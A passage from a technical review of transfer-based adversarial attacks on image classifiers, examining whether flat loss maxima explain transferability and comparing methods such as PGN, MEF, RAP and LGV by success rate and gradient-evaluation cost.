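| DenseNet-121 | 83.3 | 84.2 |

PFA's lead over PGN was small but consistent, holding for all 24 pairs of surrogate and target. However, TPA beat PFA from DenseNet-121 to the Swin transformer, with 79.6% against 77.2%. With two surrogates together, PFA averaged 88.0% and PGN 86.9% over all nine models, including the surrogates. Against seven defences, PFA averaged 61.3% and PGN 59.4%.

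PFA and PGN used the same number of random points, but PFA needed 300 gradient evaluations per image and PGN only 100. In the ablations, PFA's transfer improved with more random points up to about 25, and with more path points up to about 30. On most targets, it was best with $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.2 and declined when the path was given more weight. PGN with 15 random points, or plain averaging with 30, would have matched PFA's 300 evaluations. Without either comparison, a lead of one or two percentage points could come entirely from the extra computation.

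## Does flatness explain the transfer?

Attacks that search for flat maxima usually transfer better than MI-FGSM. But they also average more gradients, run for more iterations or step in a different direction, so flatness could cause the better transfer or be a side effect of whatever does.

### Rank correlations across nine attacks

In the 2024 version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues ranked nine attacks by how well their adversarial examples transferred. They compared this ranking with two measures of sharpness on the surrogate, the slope of the loss and its standard deviation over the neighbourhood. The rank correlations lay between −0.87 and −1. A correlation of −1 means that attacks with lower sharpness always transfer better. With nine attacks, −0.87 is still close to that, and could arise from one attack three places out of order and two pairs of neighbours swapped.

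Chance is an unlikely explanation, since two unrelated rankings of nine attacks would match perfectly only once in 362,880 cases. However, the nine attacks are not independent, because six of the eight baselines that Qiu and colleagues use in their main experiments are variants of the momentum attack. The two sharpness measures would also rank the attacks in almost the same order where the loss is nearly linear, because the standard deviation of the loss over random neighbours is then proportional to the length of the gradient.

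The larger problem is that other properties of the attacks vary along with flatness. In the 2025 version, Qiu and colleagues report success rates for twelve existing attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. Three momentum attacks that compute one gradient per step reached between 50.5% and 60.2%. Of the seven that sample many nearby points at each step, six reached between 72.8% and 89.4%, and TPA reached 60.5%. The number of sampled points would therefore also correlate with transfer. Averaging gradients might produce flatter examples and, separately, a direction that works on more models, as Wu and colleagues' single-step tests suggest. Flatness and transfer would then correlate whether or not one caused the other.

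These rankings also compare whole attacks, whereas Ge and colleagues' assumption is about two adversarial examples made from the same image. One attack's examples could be flatter and transfer better on average than another's, even if the steeper examples within each attack transferred more often. A closer test would run one attack many times on the same image with different random points, keep the examples with equal loss on the surrogate, and check whether the flatter ones fool more targets.

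### A bound on the gap between two models

Qiu and colleagues added a theoretical argument in the 2025 version. They reason that an attacker needs a high loss on the surrogate and a small gap between the surrogate's loss $J$ and the target's loss $J'$. Their theorem bounds this gap for a perturbation $\delta$ no longer than the neighbourhood radius $r$:

$$\left| J'(x + \delta) - J(x + \delta) \right| \le \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{\|\delta\|^n}{n!} \left[ \bar{R}_n(x) + C_n(x) + \bar{R}'_n(x) \right] .$$

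The terms in the bracket are averages over neighbours $x'$ of the clean image $x$:

- $\bar{R}_n$ is the surrogate's flatness of order $n$, the mean of $\|\nabla^n J(x') - \nabla^n J(x)\|$.
- $\bar{R}'_n$ is the same quantity for the target.
- $C_n$ is the discrepancy between the models, the mean of $\|\nabla^n J'(x') - \nabla^n J(x')\|$.

Order 0 concerns the loss itself, order 1 its gradient and order 2 its Hessian. Low values of $\bar{R}_n$ mean a flat loss.

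The proof expands both losses in a Taylor series around $x$ and subtracts one from the other, which leaves, at each order, the difference between the two models' derivatives at $x$. The triangle inequality bounds the size of this difference by the sum of three distances: between the target's derivatives at $x$ and $x'$, between the target's and surrogate's derivatives at $x'$, and between the surrogate's derivatives at $x'$ and $x$. Averaging over $x'$ gives the bracket.

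The attacker does not know the target model, so Qiu and colleagues treat the surrogate's flatness as the only term the attacker can control. They conclude that improving it is "both necessary and sufficient" for better transfer in practice, but the theorem establishes neither necessity nor sufficiency.

An upper bound cannot show that flatness is necessary, because the gap can be small even when the bound is large. If the target is an exact copy of the surrogate, the gap is zero for every image, including one on a sharp peak. Transfer does not require a small gap either. With 1,000 categories, a loss above about 6.9 guarantees a mistake, because the correct label has a probability below 1/1,000. An adversarial example with a loss of 7 on the target therefore succeeds whether its loss on the surrogate is 7 or 70.

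The bound also does not show that flatness is sufficient for transfer. A flatter surrogate reduces one of the bound's three terms, which lowers the limit on the gap, but the gap may already have been far below that limit. The other two terms can also keep the limit high however flat the surrogate is.

### Flatness around the wrong image

A more basic problem with the theorem is that its flatness terms describe the neighbourhood of the clean image, which the attacker cannot change. Once the attacker has chosen an image and a surrogate, only the length of $\delta$ affects the right-hand side, which is smallest when $\delta = 0$. Two perturbations of equal length therefore have the same bound, even if one leads to a sharp peak and the other to a flat one.

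A simpler inequality avoids this. Applying the same three moves to the losses at the adversarial example gives

$$\left| J'(x^{adv}) - J(x^{adv}) \right| \le \mathbb{E}\left| J(x') - J(x^{adv}) \right| + \mathbb{E}\left| J'(x') - J(x') \right| + \mathbb{E}\left| J'(x') - J'(x^{adv}) \right| ,$$

where $x'$ is now a random neighbour of $x^{adv}$. This holds for any two models and uses no derivatives. The earlier two-peak example, in which the target's loss is the surrogate's shifted by 0.3, shows how much each term contributes. For an image at the top of each of the surrogate's peaks and a radius of 0.1, the values are:

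| Peak | Change in surrogate's loss | Difference between models | Change in target's loss | Bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.17 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 6.17 | 4.50 |
| Flat | 0.007 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The surrogate's sharpness makes up less than 3% of the bound at the sharp peak. The flat peak has a far lower bound mainly because the other two terms are also 25 times smaller, and they are smaller only because the target is assumed to have the same shape as the surrogate in this example. If the target's shape were unrelated, moving to a flatter part of the surrogate's loss would lower the bound by about 0.16 and might leave the other two terms unchanged. The link between flatness and transfer therefore depends on Gubri and colleagues' conjecture about shifted loss surfaces, which the inequality cannot replace.

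### The higher orders

Qiu and colleagues argue from the factor $\|\delta\|^n/n!$ that higher orders contribute very little and that zeroth-order flatness matters most. This requires $\|\delta\|$ to be much less than 1. But at the usual budget, a perturbation of an image in the standard test bed can have a Euclidean length of about 32. The factor is then 1, 32, 528 and about 5,700 for orders zero to three, and it keeps growing until the 32nd order, where it reaches about nine trillion.

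Measuring the perturbation by its largest pixel change only moves the large factor from the perturbation to the gradient. The perturbation's length falls to 16/255, or 0.063, but the proof then needs a matching measure for the derivatives. For the gradient this is the $L_1$ norm, which can be 518 times the Euclidean norm, and $0.063 \times 518$ is again about 32.

The two Taylor series in the proof also need not equal the losses at $x + \delta$. In a network built from rectifier units, the series around the clean image describes only the linear piece that contains that image, so it does not account for the changes in slope between the clean image and the adversarial one.

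The theorem's emphasis on order 0 suggests that attacks based on the loss should transfer better than those based on its gradient. The next table tests this with rates that Qiu and colleagues published in 2025, averaged over seven ordinary targets for each surrogate. EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients along the previous step's direction, has no flatness criterion.

| Attack | Criterion | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-101 | From Inception v3 | From Inception v4 |
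|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEM | Mean loss | 91.2 | 90.5 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| APP | Mean loss | 87.4 | 86.9 | 74.7 | 73.2 |
| RAP | Lowest loss | 77.3 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 79.9 |
| PGN | Gradient norm | 89.8 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| GNP | Gradient norm | 77.1 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| TPA | Gradient norm | 69.9 | 69.1 | 59.7 | 63.5 |
| EMI-FGSM | None | 80.9 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 80.4 |

The order of the flatness criterion does not predict how the attacks rank. FEM transfers better than PGN from the two ResNets but worse from the two Inceptions. PGN also does much better against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, with a success rate of 45.6% from ResNet-50 compared with 31.4% for FEM. PGN's algorithm uses both orders and twice as many gradients, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the gradient penalty. EMI-FGSM has no flatness objective, yet it beats RAP, GNP and TPA from every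 surrogate. Other papers report much better results for RAP and TPA, so their positions here are uncertain, but success clearly depends on more than the kind of flatness an attack is designed to find.

### From the theorem to an attack

Qiu and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their maximin expected flatness attack (MEF). It looks for the small region near the adversarial example with the lowest mean loss, and raises that mean:

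$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{x^c \in B_\gamma(x^{adv})} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \in B_\xi(x^c)} \left[ J(x', y) \right] .$$

The centre $x^c$ of the small region can lie up to $\gamma = 2\varepsilon$ away from the adversarial example, and the region has a radius of $\xi = 0.15\varepsilon$. MEF therefore combines RAP's search for a nearby point where the attack is weak with FEM's averaging.

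Qiu and colleagues derive this objective from a penalty on the unevenness of the region by assuming that the loss at $x^c$ is about the same as at $x^{adv}$, and that no point in the region has a higher loss than its centre. The first assumption is doubtful for centres up to 32 brightness levels away. The second is odd for a region chosen because its loss is uneven. The objective is still sensible, but the theorem does little to support it, and MEF's success would not confirm the theorem.

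In their ablation, Qiu and colleagues attribute a gain of about 10 percentage points to adding momentum to the search for the weak region. Momentum changes how the attack searches, but not the objective. Much of the difference between two flatness attacks can therefore come from how they search.

### The dispute with TPA

Fan and colleagues' bound, the theory behind TPA, includes second derivatives, and they conclude that flatness alone does not guarantee transfer. Qiu and colleagues misdescribe both the theory and the conclusion. They say the theory is limited to first-order flatness, and that this led Fan and colleagues to conclude mistakenly that flatness has minimal influence on transfer. Fan and colleagues also built an attack that penalises the gradient norm, which would make little sense if they thought flatness unimportant.

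In both theories, the bound contains a term for the difference between the models, and a flat surrogate does not remove that term.

### A bound for several surrogates

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* instead treats the models as random draws. The SAM bound assumes a single distribution, so the paper uses separate distributions for surrogate and target models and adds a term to the bound for the difference between them.

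Let $R_T$ be the average failure of an adversarial example over the target distribution, so that low values mean a successful attack, and let $\hat{R}_S$ be its average failure over $K$ surrogates. With high probability over the choice of surrogates,

$$R_T(x^{adv}) \le \max_{\|n\|_2 \le \rho} \hat{R}_S(x^{adv} + n) + \frac{1}{c_1} D + c_2 \tau + e_K .$$

The first term, the attack's failure at the worst neighbour within a distance $\rho$, is RAP's criterion in another form. It equals the failure at the adversarial example plus the sharpness around it. The second term contains the adversarial model discrepancy $D$, which compares surrogates and targets only on images whose average failure on the surrogate distribution is at most $\tau$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set a trade-off between the discrepancy and $\tau$. The last term, $e_K$, accounts for the limited number of surrogates.

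The discrepancy term distinguishes this bound from the SAM bound, but its simplest version adds little information. In that version, $D$ is the largest difference between average failure on the targets and on the surrogates, over all images that succeed on the surrogates. The adversarial example is one of those images, so its difference cannot exceed $D$ by definition. The attacker also cannot compute $D$ without access to the targets.

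The size of $e_K$ matters more in practice. It is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \, \log(1 + \varepsilon^2 / \rho^2)}{4(K - 1)}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With one surrogate the denominator is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee for the typical transfer attack. With 40 surrogates, the usual budget and $\rho = 16/255$, the expression is about 35 for an image from the standard test bed. The simplest version assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so the bound has no force there.

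Increasing $\rho$ to 3 brings the expression down to about 0.87, but the first term then includes every neighbour within a Euclidean distance of 3. Gubri and colleagues use that distance as the whole budget in their Euclidean attacks. It is far enough to change many predictions, so the worst neighbour may well be an image the surrogates classify correctly. The last term is thus too large at a small radius, and increasing the radius makes the first term too large instead.

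The paper concludes that sharpness alone does not guarantee high transferability. This agrees with Fan and colleagues but contradicts Qiu and colleagues' claim that a flat surrogate is enough.

### The attack derived from it

The resulting attack, model-diversity-compatible reverse adversarial perturbation (DRAP), tries to reduce both the discrepancy and the sharpness. To cover more targets, it uses four kinds of surrogates: convolutional and transformer-like networks, each with ordinary or adversarial training. It also takes several sets of weights from the training run of each kind. These sets are related, but the bound assumes independent draws.

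RAP would search for one reverse perturbation that lowers the average loss of all the surrogates. DRAP searches separately for each surrogate, which is a harsher test. Suppose two surrogates have losses of 2 and 8 at one image and 8 and 2 at a neighbouring image. The average is 5 at both images, so a shared search finds no drop in loss, while separate searches find a loss of 2 for each surrogate. DRAP then updates the adversarial example using one surrogate at a time, with momentum and RAP's late start.

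*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates* reports ablations in which flatness and diversity each contribute to transfer. Most earlier attacks pursued only one of the two. The paper classes RAP, PGN, TPA and MEF as attacks that control sharpness, and random resizing, shifting and SSA as attacks that imitate a wider range of models.

Combining image alterations with a search for flatness gives mixed results, though it should help if the two work by separate mechanisms. In Qiu and colleagues' tests from ResNet-50 to Inception-ResNet v2, ten-step MEF alone had a success rate of 83.7% and SSA alone 83.0%, while the combination reached 81.6%. Adding random resizing to MEF raised its rate to 89.7%. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, adding random shifts raised MEF's rate from 64.5% to 77.4%. Some image alterations thus seem to have much the same effect as a search for flatness, while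 others seem to have a different one.

### Flatter surrogates: LGV

An attacker can change the surrogate and keep the search simple, instead of searching for a flat maximum on a given surrogate. Gubri and colleagues did this with LGV (large geometric vicinity). They trained an already trained ResNet-50 for ten more epochs at a high, constant learning rate, saving the weights four times per epoch. The high rate moves the network out of its original minimum and across a wider region of low loss.

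The attack is ordinary I-FGSM with 50 steps, each of which computes its gradient on one of the 40 saved models. It therefore uses the same number of gradient evaluations as an attack on a single network, although the surrogate needs extra training. Gubri and colleagues tested it with a small budget of 4/255 on 2,000 ImageNet images that all eight targets classified correctly. They repeated the test three times with different surrogates and images.

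They also tested two simpler surrogates. One adds random noise to the original weights at each step, and the other is a single network whose weights are the average of the 40 saved sets. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column is the average over all eight targets.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
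| Original network | 45.3 | 29.6 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| Original with random noise | 60.6 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 | 31.4 |
| Averaged network | 84.9 | 63.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 | 50.3 |
| Averaged with random noise | 90.2 | 71.7 | 49.9 | 47.4 | 13.5 | 55.8 |
| All 40 models (LGV) | 95.4 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 | 70.9 |

The averaged network lies in a much flatter region of weight space than the original. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which measures curvature in the sharpest direction, was 30, compared with 558 for the original. The trace of the Hessian was 1,837, compared with 16,258. When Gubri and colleagues moved the weights a distance of 100 in random directions, the loss on ordinary images rose by 0.40 for the averaged network and by 6.67 for the original.

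The averaged network's success rate is more than double the original's, so flatness in weight space is associated with transfer in this comparison. The averaged network classifies 72.2% of test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original, so better accuracy does not explain its higher success rate.

Other results from the same experiments limit how much flatness can explain. Single models from the set of 40 were also flatter than the original, with an average largest eigenvalue of 168 and a trace of 4,295, but they transferred less well when used alone. Gubri and colleagues conclude that one flat model from LGV is not enough and that other factors are involved. Using all 40 models in turn raises average success 21 points above that of the averaged network. That gain comes from the differences between the models, since the averaged network is already flatter than its members.

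The directions in which the models differ also matter. Gubri and colleagues ran LGV on a second, independently trained network and added the resulting weight differences to the first averaged network. This surrogate beat the one with random noise by 8.6 points on average but was 7.5 points worse than the original LGV. Separately trained networks therefore share some useful directions, which random noise mostly misses.

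### Flatness in weights and in inputs

These measurements all concern the weights, but the argument for flat maxima is about the pixels. To connect the two, Gubri and colleagues plotted losses on a plane through the clean image, an adversarial example made with LGV and one made on the original network. Averaged over 500 images, LGV's loss was smoother than the original network's, and its adversarial examples lay in a wide region of high loss. The original network had sharp maxima that the attack moved towards. The target's contours looked like a shifted version of LGV's, especially when the target was another ResNet-50. This is the most direct evidence for the conjecture about shifted surfaces, although a plane shows only two of the many directions in which an image can change.

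There is a mathematical reason for the two kinds of flatness to occur together. Suppose that the first layer of a network multiplies the image $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. The gradient with respect to the weights is $g x^\top$, and the gradient with respect to the image is $W^\top g$. Hence

$$\|\nabla_x J\|_2 \le \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2} \, \|\nabla_W J\|_F ,$$

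where $\|W\|_2$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the root of the sum of squared entries. For a given image and a given size of $W$, a small gradient in the weights therefore forces a small gradient in the pixels. Convolutional layers use the same weights at many positions, where contributions to the weight gradient can cancel, so for them the inequality is only a rough guide.

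The attacks in earlier sections partly separate the effect of flatness in the surrogate's weights from that of flatness around the image. RAP and PGN improve transfer without changing the weights, so a flatter weight region is not necessary for better transfer. LGV changes the weights, the shape of the loss around the image and the variety of gradients at once, so we cannot tell from its success which of these matters.

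The rescaling used in the argument against flat minima changes the curvature in weight space but not the function that the network computes. An attack that uses only gradients with respect to the pixels would therefore produce the same adversarial examples before and after the rescaling, and they would transfer equally well. For a single fixed surrogate, flatness in the weights can affect transfer only if it comes with a change in that function. Flatness has a more direct role in LGV, where the extra training moves through weight space to collect the 40 models.

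## What each method costs and what the extra computation buys

LGV does its extra computation while preparing the surrogate, and each step of the attack still needs only one gradient. Attacks that search a neighbourhood repeat their extra computation for every image, and at published settings they use between 11 and 340 times as many gradient evaluations as MI-FGSM.

### Gradient evaluations per image

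The table below includes one attack not yet discussed, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), from *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*. Like FEM, GGS averages the gradients at 20 nearby points, but it chooses the points one after another. To choose each new point, it moves every pixel by a random amount in the direction that raised the loss at the previous point. MEF chooses its points using gradients from the previous attack step. Neither GGS nor MEF needs extra evaluations to choose its points.

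The last column gives the smallest number of consecutive rounds that an attack needs if it computes all independent gradients at the same time.

| Attack | Arithmetic | Evaluations per image | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 × 1 | 10 | 10 |
| EMI-FGSM | 10 × 11 | 110 | 10 |
| FEM and APP, 20 points | 10 × 20 | 200 | 10 |
| MEF | 10 × 20 | 200 | 10 |
| GGS | 10 × 20 | 200 | 200 |
| GNP | 100 × 2 | 200 | 200 |
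| VMI-FGSM | 10 × (1 + 20) | 210 | 10 |
| PGN | 10 × 20 × 2 | 400 | 20 |
| TPA | 20 × (1 + 10 × 2) | 420 | 40 |
| NHTR | 10 × 20 × 3 | 600 | 20 |
| AFA | 10 × 20 × 4 | 800 | 230 |
| RAP, 8 inner steps | 100 + 300 × 9 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| RAP, 10 inner steps | 100 + 300 × 11 | 3,400 | 3,400 |

RAP has two rows because Ge and colleagues list ten inner steps in their experimental settings and eight in an appendix. Qin and colleagues used eight. Both rows include the late start, so the first 100 iterations take one evaluation each.

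### From evaluations to seconds

Ge and colleagues timed RAP and PGN on the same graphics card, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ten images per batch. RAP took 207.19 seconds per batch and PGN took 29.85, a ratio of 6.9. Based on the counts in the table, the ratio should be 7.0 if RAP took eight inner steps and 8.5 if it took ten. The timed runs therefore probably used eight, which works out to about 0.074 seconds per evaluation of the batch in both attacks.

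The number of gradients predicts running time less well when an attack computes several at once. All 20 of FEM's points are known at the start of a step, so a graphics card can process them as one batch and finish the attack in ten rounds. Memory use grows with the number of points, because each needs its own stored intermediate results for the backward pass. PGN's published algorithm processes its points one at a time, which uses less memory but takes longer. RAP's inner steps can't be batched this way, because each starts where the last one ended. GGS also needs each gradient before it can place the next point, so for a single image it could be much slower than MEF, even though both compute the same number of gradients.

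Parallel processing doesn't reduce the total work. If a large batch of different images already fully uses the GPU, adding the sample points to the batch saves little time, and the number of evaluations is again a good guide to running time.

NHTR computes 50% more gradients than PGN but took only 18% longer, possibly because it can compute its uphill and downhill gradients together and so needs no more rounds. Long and colleagues' PGN runs took about 7 seconds per batch of ten images, less than a quarter of the time Ge and colleagues measured, so times from different papers are not comparable.

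Reusing gradients also takes memory. Qiu and colleagues' attack keeps the gradients for its sample points from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues report that their later sampling scheme uses 412 MB less memory and takes 0.4 seconds less than the one in that attack.

### The penalty and the sampling

PGN differs from MI-FGSM in sampling random points and in mixing each point's gradient with one taken slightly downhill. Ge and colleagues tested the mixing without the random sampling by adding it to several existing attacks. It raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM from 43.3% to 46.5% and that of VMI-FGSM from 59.8% to 63.5%. These published averages include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools every time, so the next table leaves it out and averages over the six unseen targets, in per cent.

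| Attack from Inception v3 | Without the mixture | With the mixture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.4 | 20.4 | 3.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 33.9 | 37.7 | 3.8 |
| EMI-FGSM | 52.2 | 54.7 | 2.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 53.1 | 57.4 | 4.3 |
| RAP | 63.6 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

The full PGN attack averages 72.8% on the same six targets, so the mixture alone accounts for about 4 of the 39 points that separate PGN from MI-FGSM. The mixture might help more when the attack also samples random points, so this test doesn't show how much each part contributes to PGN's success.

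The test of finite-difference step sizes completes the comparison by showing the effect of sampling with almost no penalty, because the shortest step keeps the sampling but nearly removes the penalty. On Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2, sampling adds about 37 points to MI-FGSM's average, and restoring the penalty adds another 6.

PGN gains those 6 points with twice as many distinct gradients, using 400 evaluations where plain averaging over 20 points uses 200. Ge and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which is plain averaging over 40 random points at PGN's radius of $3\varepsilon$, also 400 evaluations. If PGN still did better, a gradient taken downhill would be more useful than one at a new random point.

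PGN samples within $3\varepsilon$ of the image and VMI-FGSM within $1.5\varepsilon$, so any comparison between them also reflects the difference in radius. VMI-FGSM with the gradient mixture is still 15 points behind PGN. The remaining gap must come from other differences, such as PGN's wider neighbourhood and its use of averaged gradients directly rather than as a correction to the next step. A fair test of the penalty would use the same radius with and without it or, ideally, tune the radius separately for each version.

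In the GGS paper, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, plain random sampling had an average success rate of 63.7% on eight unseen targets, compared with 73.8% for PGN and 79.9% for GGS. If plain sampling used the same 20 points and radius of $2\varepsilon$ as GGS, then choosing the sample points better added 16 percentage points without extra computation. The gain depends on what guides the choice, since using the sum of all earlier gradients in the step lowered success to 58.8%.

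Adding GGS to PGN raised PGN's average over all nine models, including the surrogate, from 76.5% to 83.2%. GGS alone reached 82.1% with half as many evaluations. The penalty therefore added only about one percentage point when the attack used GGS to choose its points, although the radius may have differed between the two versions.

### More points or more steps

Ge and colleagues varied the number of random points in PGN and found that transfer was weakest with one. Success rose quickly up to 12 points and only slightly after that. An attacker could therefore use 12 points and lose little transfer, with 240 evaluations instead of 400.

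The random error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so going from one point to 12 removes 71% of it, while going from 12 to 20 removes only another 7% of the original error.

Qiu and colleagues tested both ways of adding computation to MEF. Increasing the number of points from 5 to 20 improved success by 6.4%, with little gain beyond 15, while increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 improved it by 37.2%. Each change quadruples the evaluations, so the extra steps were a much better use of them. If the five-step runs kept the usual step size, however, they could have used only half the perturbation budget, and the result may overstate the value of steps.

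Doubling MEF's steps from the usual 10 to 20 raised its average success over four surrogates from 89.9% to 94.8% on ordinary convolutional targets. MI-FGSM did not improve with more iterations in Qin and colleagues' tests, so the benefit of more steps seems to depend on a good gradient at each step.

### Comparisons at 200 and 400 evaluations

Qiu and colleagues designed a 20-step version of MEF that uses 400 evaluations, the same as PGN, to make the comparison fair. Their tests also include FEM and APP, which average gradients without a penalty. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The second group contains three transformers and two networks built from multilayer perceptrons.

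| Attack | Evaluations | Seven ordinary convolutional networks | Five transformers and perceptron networks | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 62.9 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| APP | 200 | 87.4 | 52.7 | 46.6 |
| FEM | 200 | 91.2 | 52.5 | 44.3 |
| MEF, 10 steps | 200 | 92.8 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 79.6 | 42.1 | 32.0 |
| PGN | 400 | 89.8 | 58.6 | 56.0 |
| MEF, 20 steps | 400 | 96.3 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
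| TPA | 410 | 69.9 | 32.5 | 17.2 |
| RAP | 2,800 | 77.3 | 37.1 | 18.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 190 extra evaluations, which FEM adds to MI-FGSM. Against ordinary networks, FEM gains 28 points over MI-FGSM, and PGN does no better than FEM despite using another 200 evaluations. PGN leads FEM on the harder targets, by 6 points on the second group and 12 on adversarially trained networks. The penalty could explain this lead, but so could the radius, since success on adversarially trained targets keeps rising with the radius for both PGN and VMI-FGSM.

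MEF beats PGN on all three groups with half the evaluations and has no gradient penalty, so an attack can transfer well to hard targets without one. GGS also beats PGN with half the evaluations, though it moves its points towards higher loss, while MEF is designed to move them towards lower loss. The two methods may be more alike than described. MEF shifts its points using earlier gradients, and the printed listing of its full algorithm adds this shift, while the accompanying text subtracts it.

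At half the computation, MEF leads PGN by a small margin on most targets. The lead was 1.8 points on ordinary convolutional networks over all four surrogates and 1.3 on a more varied set of architectures. Qiu and colleagues report a 4-point lead in their abstract, but it was that large only on defended models. They tuned MEF's settings in an exhaustive search, and the targets in their sensitivity tests all reappear in the main results. They left the baselines at their published settings, apart from the number of samples. A lead of one or two points could therefore come from tuning.

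At equal computation, MEF's lead over PGN grows to between 6 and 9 points. This comparison favours MEF in one respect, because MEF runs for 20 steps and PGN for only ten. PGN with 20 steps and ten points per step would also use 400 evaluations and might do better than the usual version.

Qiu and colleagues also tested attacks that average over altered copies of the image, using the same 400 evaluations. Across six targets and two surrogates, random resizing averaged 41.2%, random shifting 40.6% and SSA 52.5%. On the same targets, PGN averaged 59.3%, and MEF averaged 60.9% with only 200 evaluations. Noisy copies were a better use of computation than altered ones in these tests.

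The results differ for targeted attacks, which the GGS paper ran from ResNet-50 with only ten steps. On the surrogate, PGN produced the chosen label 49.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for MI-FGSM. On the eight unseen models, MI-FGSM almost never succeeded, while PGN averaged 1.5% and GGS 8.5%. Averaging over a wide neighbourhood may slow progress towards a particular label so much that ten steps are too few. Adding PGN's penalty to GGS lowered the average targeted success rate across the surrogate and the eight unseen models from 17.7% to 12.8%.

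### Whether the extra computation buys flatness

Qiu and colleagues measured how flat the surrogate's loss was around each finished adversarial example, using 128 random neighbours within 32/255 of it. The table shows the average change in the loss and in its gradient between an example and its neighbours on ResNet-50. The last column shows the success rate on Inception v3.

| Attack | Evaluations | Change in loss | Change in gradient | Success rate (%) |
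|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 29.03 | 0.49 | 72.8 |
| FEM | 200 | 12.20 | 0.55 | 89.4 |
| APP | 200 | 2.41 | 0.47 | 83.1 |
| TPA | 410 | 2.71 | 0.18 | 60.5 |
| PGN | 400 | 2.93 | 0.37 | 86.3 |
| MEF, 10 steps | 200 | 2.20 | 0.26 | 90.6 |
| MEF, 20 steps | 400 | 2.34 | 0.10 | 95.1 |

Flatter examples don't always transfer better. The loss changes five times as much for FEM's examples as for APP's, yet FEM's transfer better. TPA's examples are much flatter than VMI-FGSM's by both measures but transfer worse. Doubling MEF's steps raises transfer by 4.5 points while making the loss slightly less flat, although the gradient becomes more stable. These figures compare whole attacks, not single examples, but they show that an attack can use its computation to increase flatness and gain little transfer from it.

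### Cheaper ways to improve transfer

Adding a second surrogate can be a better use of evaluations than taking more steps on the first. Qiu and colleagues ran the attacks on ResNet-50 and Inception v3 together by averaging the two networks' raw output scores, which takes two evaluations at every point instead of one. The table shows averages, in per cent, for the transformers and perceptron networks and for the adversarially trained networks.

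| Attack | Surrogates | Evaluations | Transformers and perceptron networks | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 10 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | Both | 20 | 39.3 | 27.9 |
| MEF, 10 steps | ResNet-50 | 200 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| MEF, 20 steps | ResNet-50 | 400 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| MEF, 10 steps | Both | 400 | 71.3 | 76.9 |

At 400 evaluations, MEF with the second network added scores 7 points higher on the first group and 13 points higher on the second than MEF with twice the steps. Most of the adversarially trained targets are versions of Inception v3, but this explains little of the benefit, because MEF with 20 steps on Inception v3 alone reaches only 65.6% on them. MI-FGSM on both surrogates nearly matches VMI-FGSM against the transformers and perceptron networks, using 20 evaluations instead of 210.

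The choice of surrogate can matter even more than the extra computation. In the GGS paper, adversarial examples made with MI-FGSM on the transformer ViT-B fooled PiT-B, another transformer, 50.1% of the time. Those made with PGN on Inception v3 fooled it only 33.4% of the time, with 40 times as many evaluations. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't rely on this advantage. One evaluation of a large transformer may also take longer than one of Inception v3.

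Some changes to the attack need no extra evaluations. Randomly shifting each of MEF's sample points raised its average success rate from 60.9% to 72.0% over the six targets and two surrogates used for the comparison with altered copies. Doubling the number of steps instead raised it only to 65.3%. Mixing small parts of other images into the sample points, a method called Admix, lowered it to 44.9%.

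The skip gradient method gives more weight to gradients that flow backwards through the connections that bypass a residual network's layers. When Ge and colleagues applied it to MI-FGSM on ResNet-18, average success over seven targets rose from 47.0% to 54.8%. Applied to PGN, it raised success only from 67.3% to 68.6%, so neighbourhood sampling seems to provide most of the same benefit already.

An attacker can also do nearly all the computation in advance. CDA trains a network to generate perturbations, and the trained network can then perturb a new image without any gradient evaluations. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, CDA averaged 65.5% over six targets, ahead of VMI-FGSM at 55.2% and behind PGN at 72.2%. Because the training takes time, this approach is most useful for perturbing many images.

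### Results from other research groups

Nearly all the evidence for each attack comes from the researchers who proposed it, but later papers rerun it as a baseline. Those results are useful because the later researchers have no reason to exaggerate a competitor's success. The table shows percentage success rates for adversarial examples generated on Inception v3.

| Attack and target | Ge and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | GGS paper |
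|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGN, Inception-ResNet v2 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 89.6 | 87.9 |
| PGN, Inception v3, adversarially trained | 64.6 | 61.1 | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| RAP, Inception-ResNet v2 | 79.3 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| RAP, Inception v3, adversarially trained | 56.9 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 44.1 |

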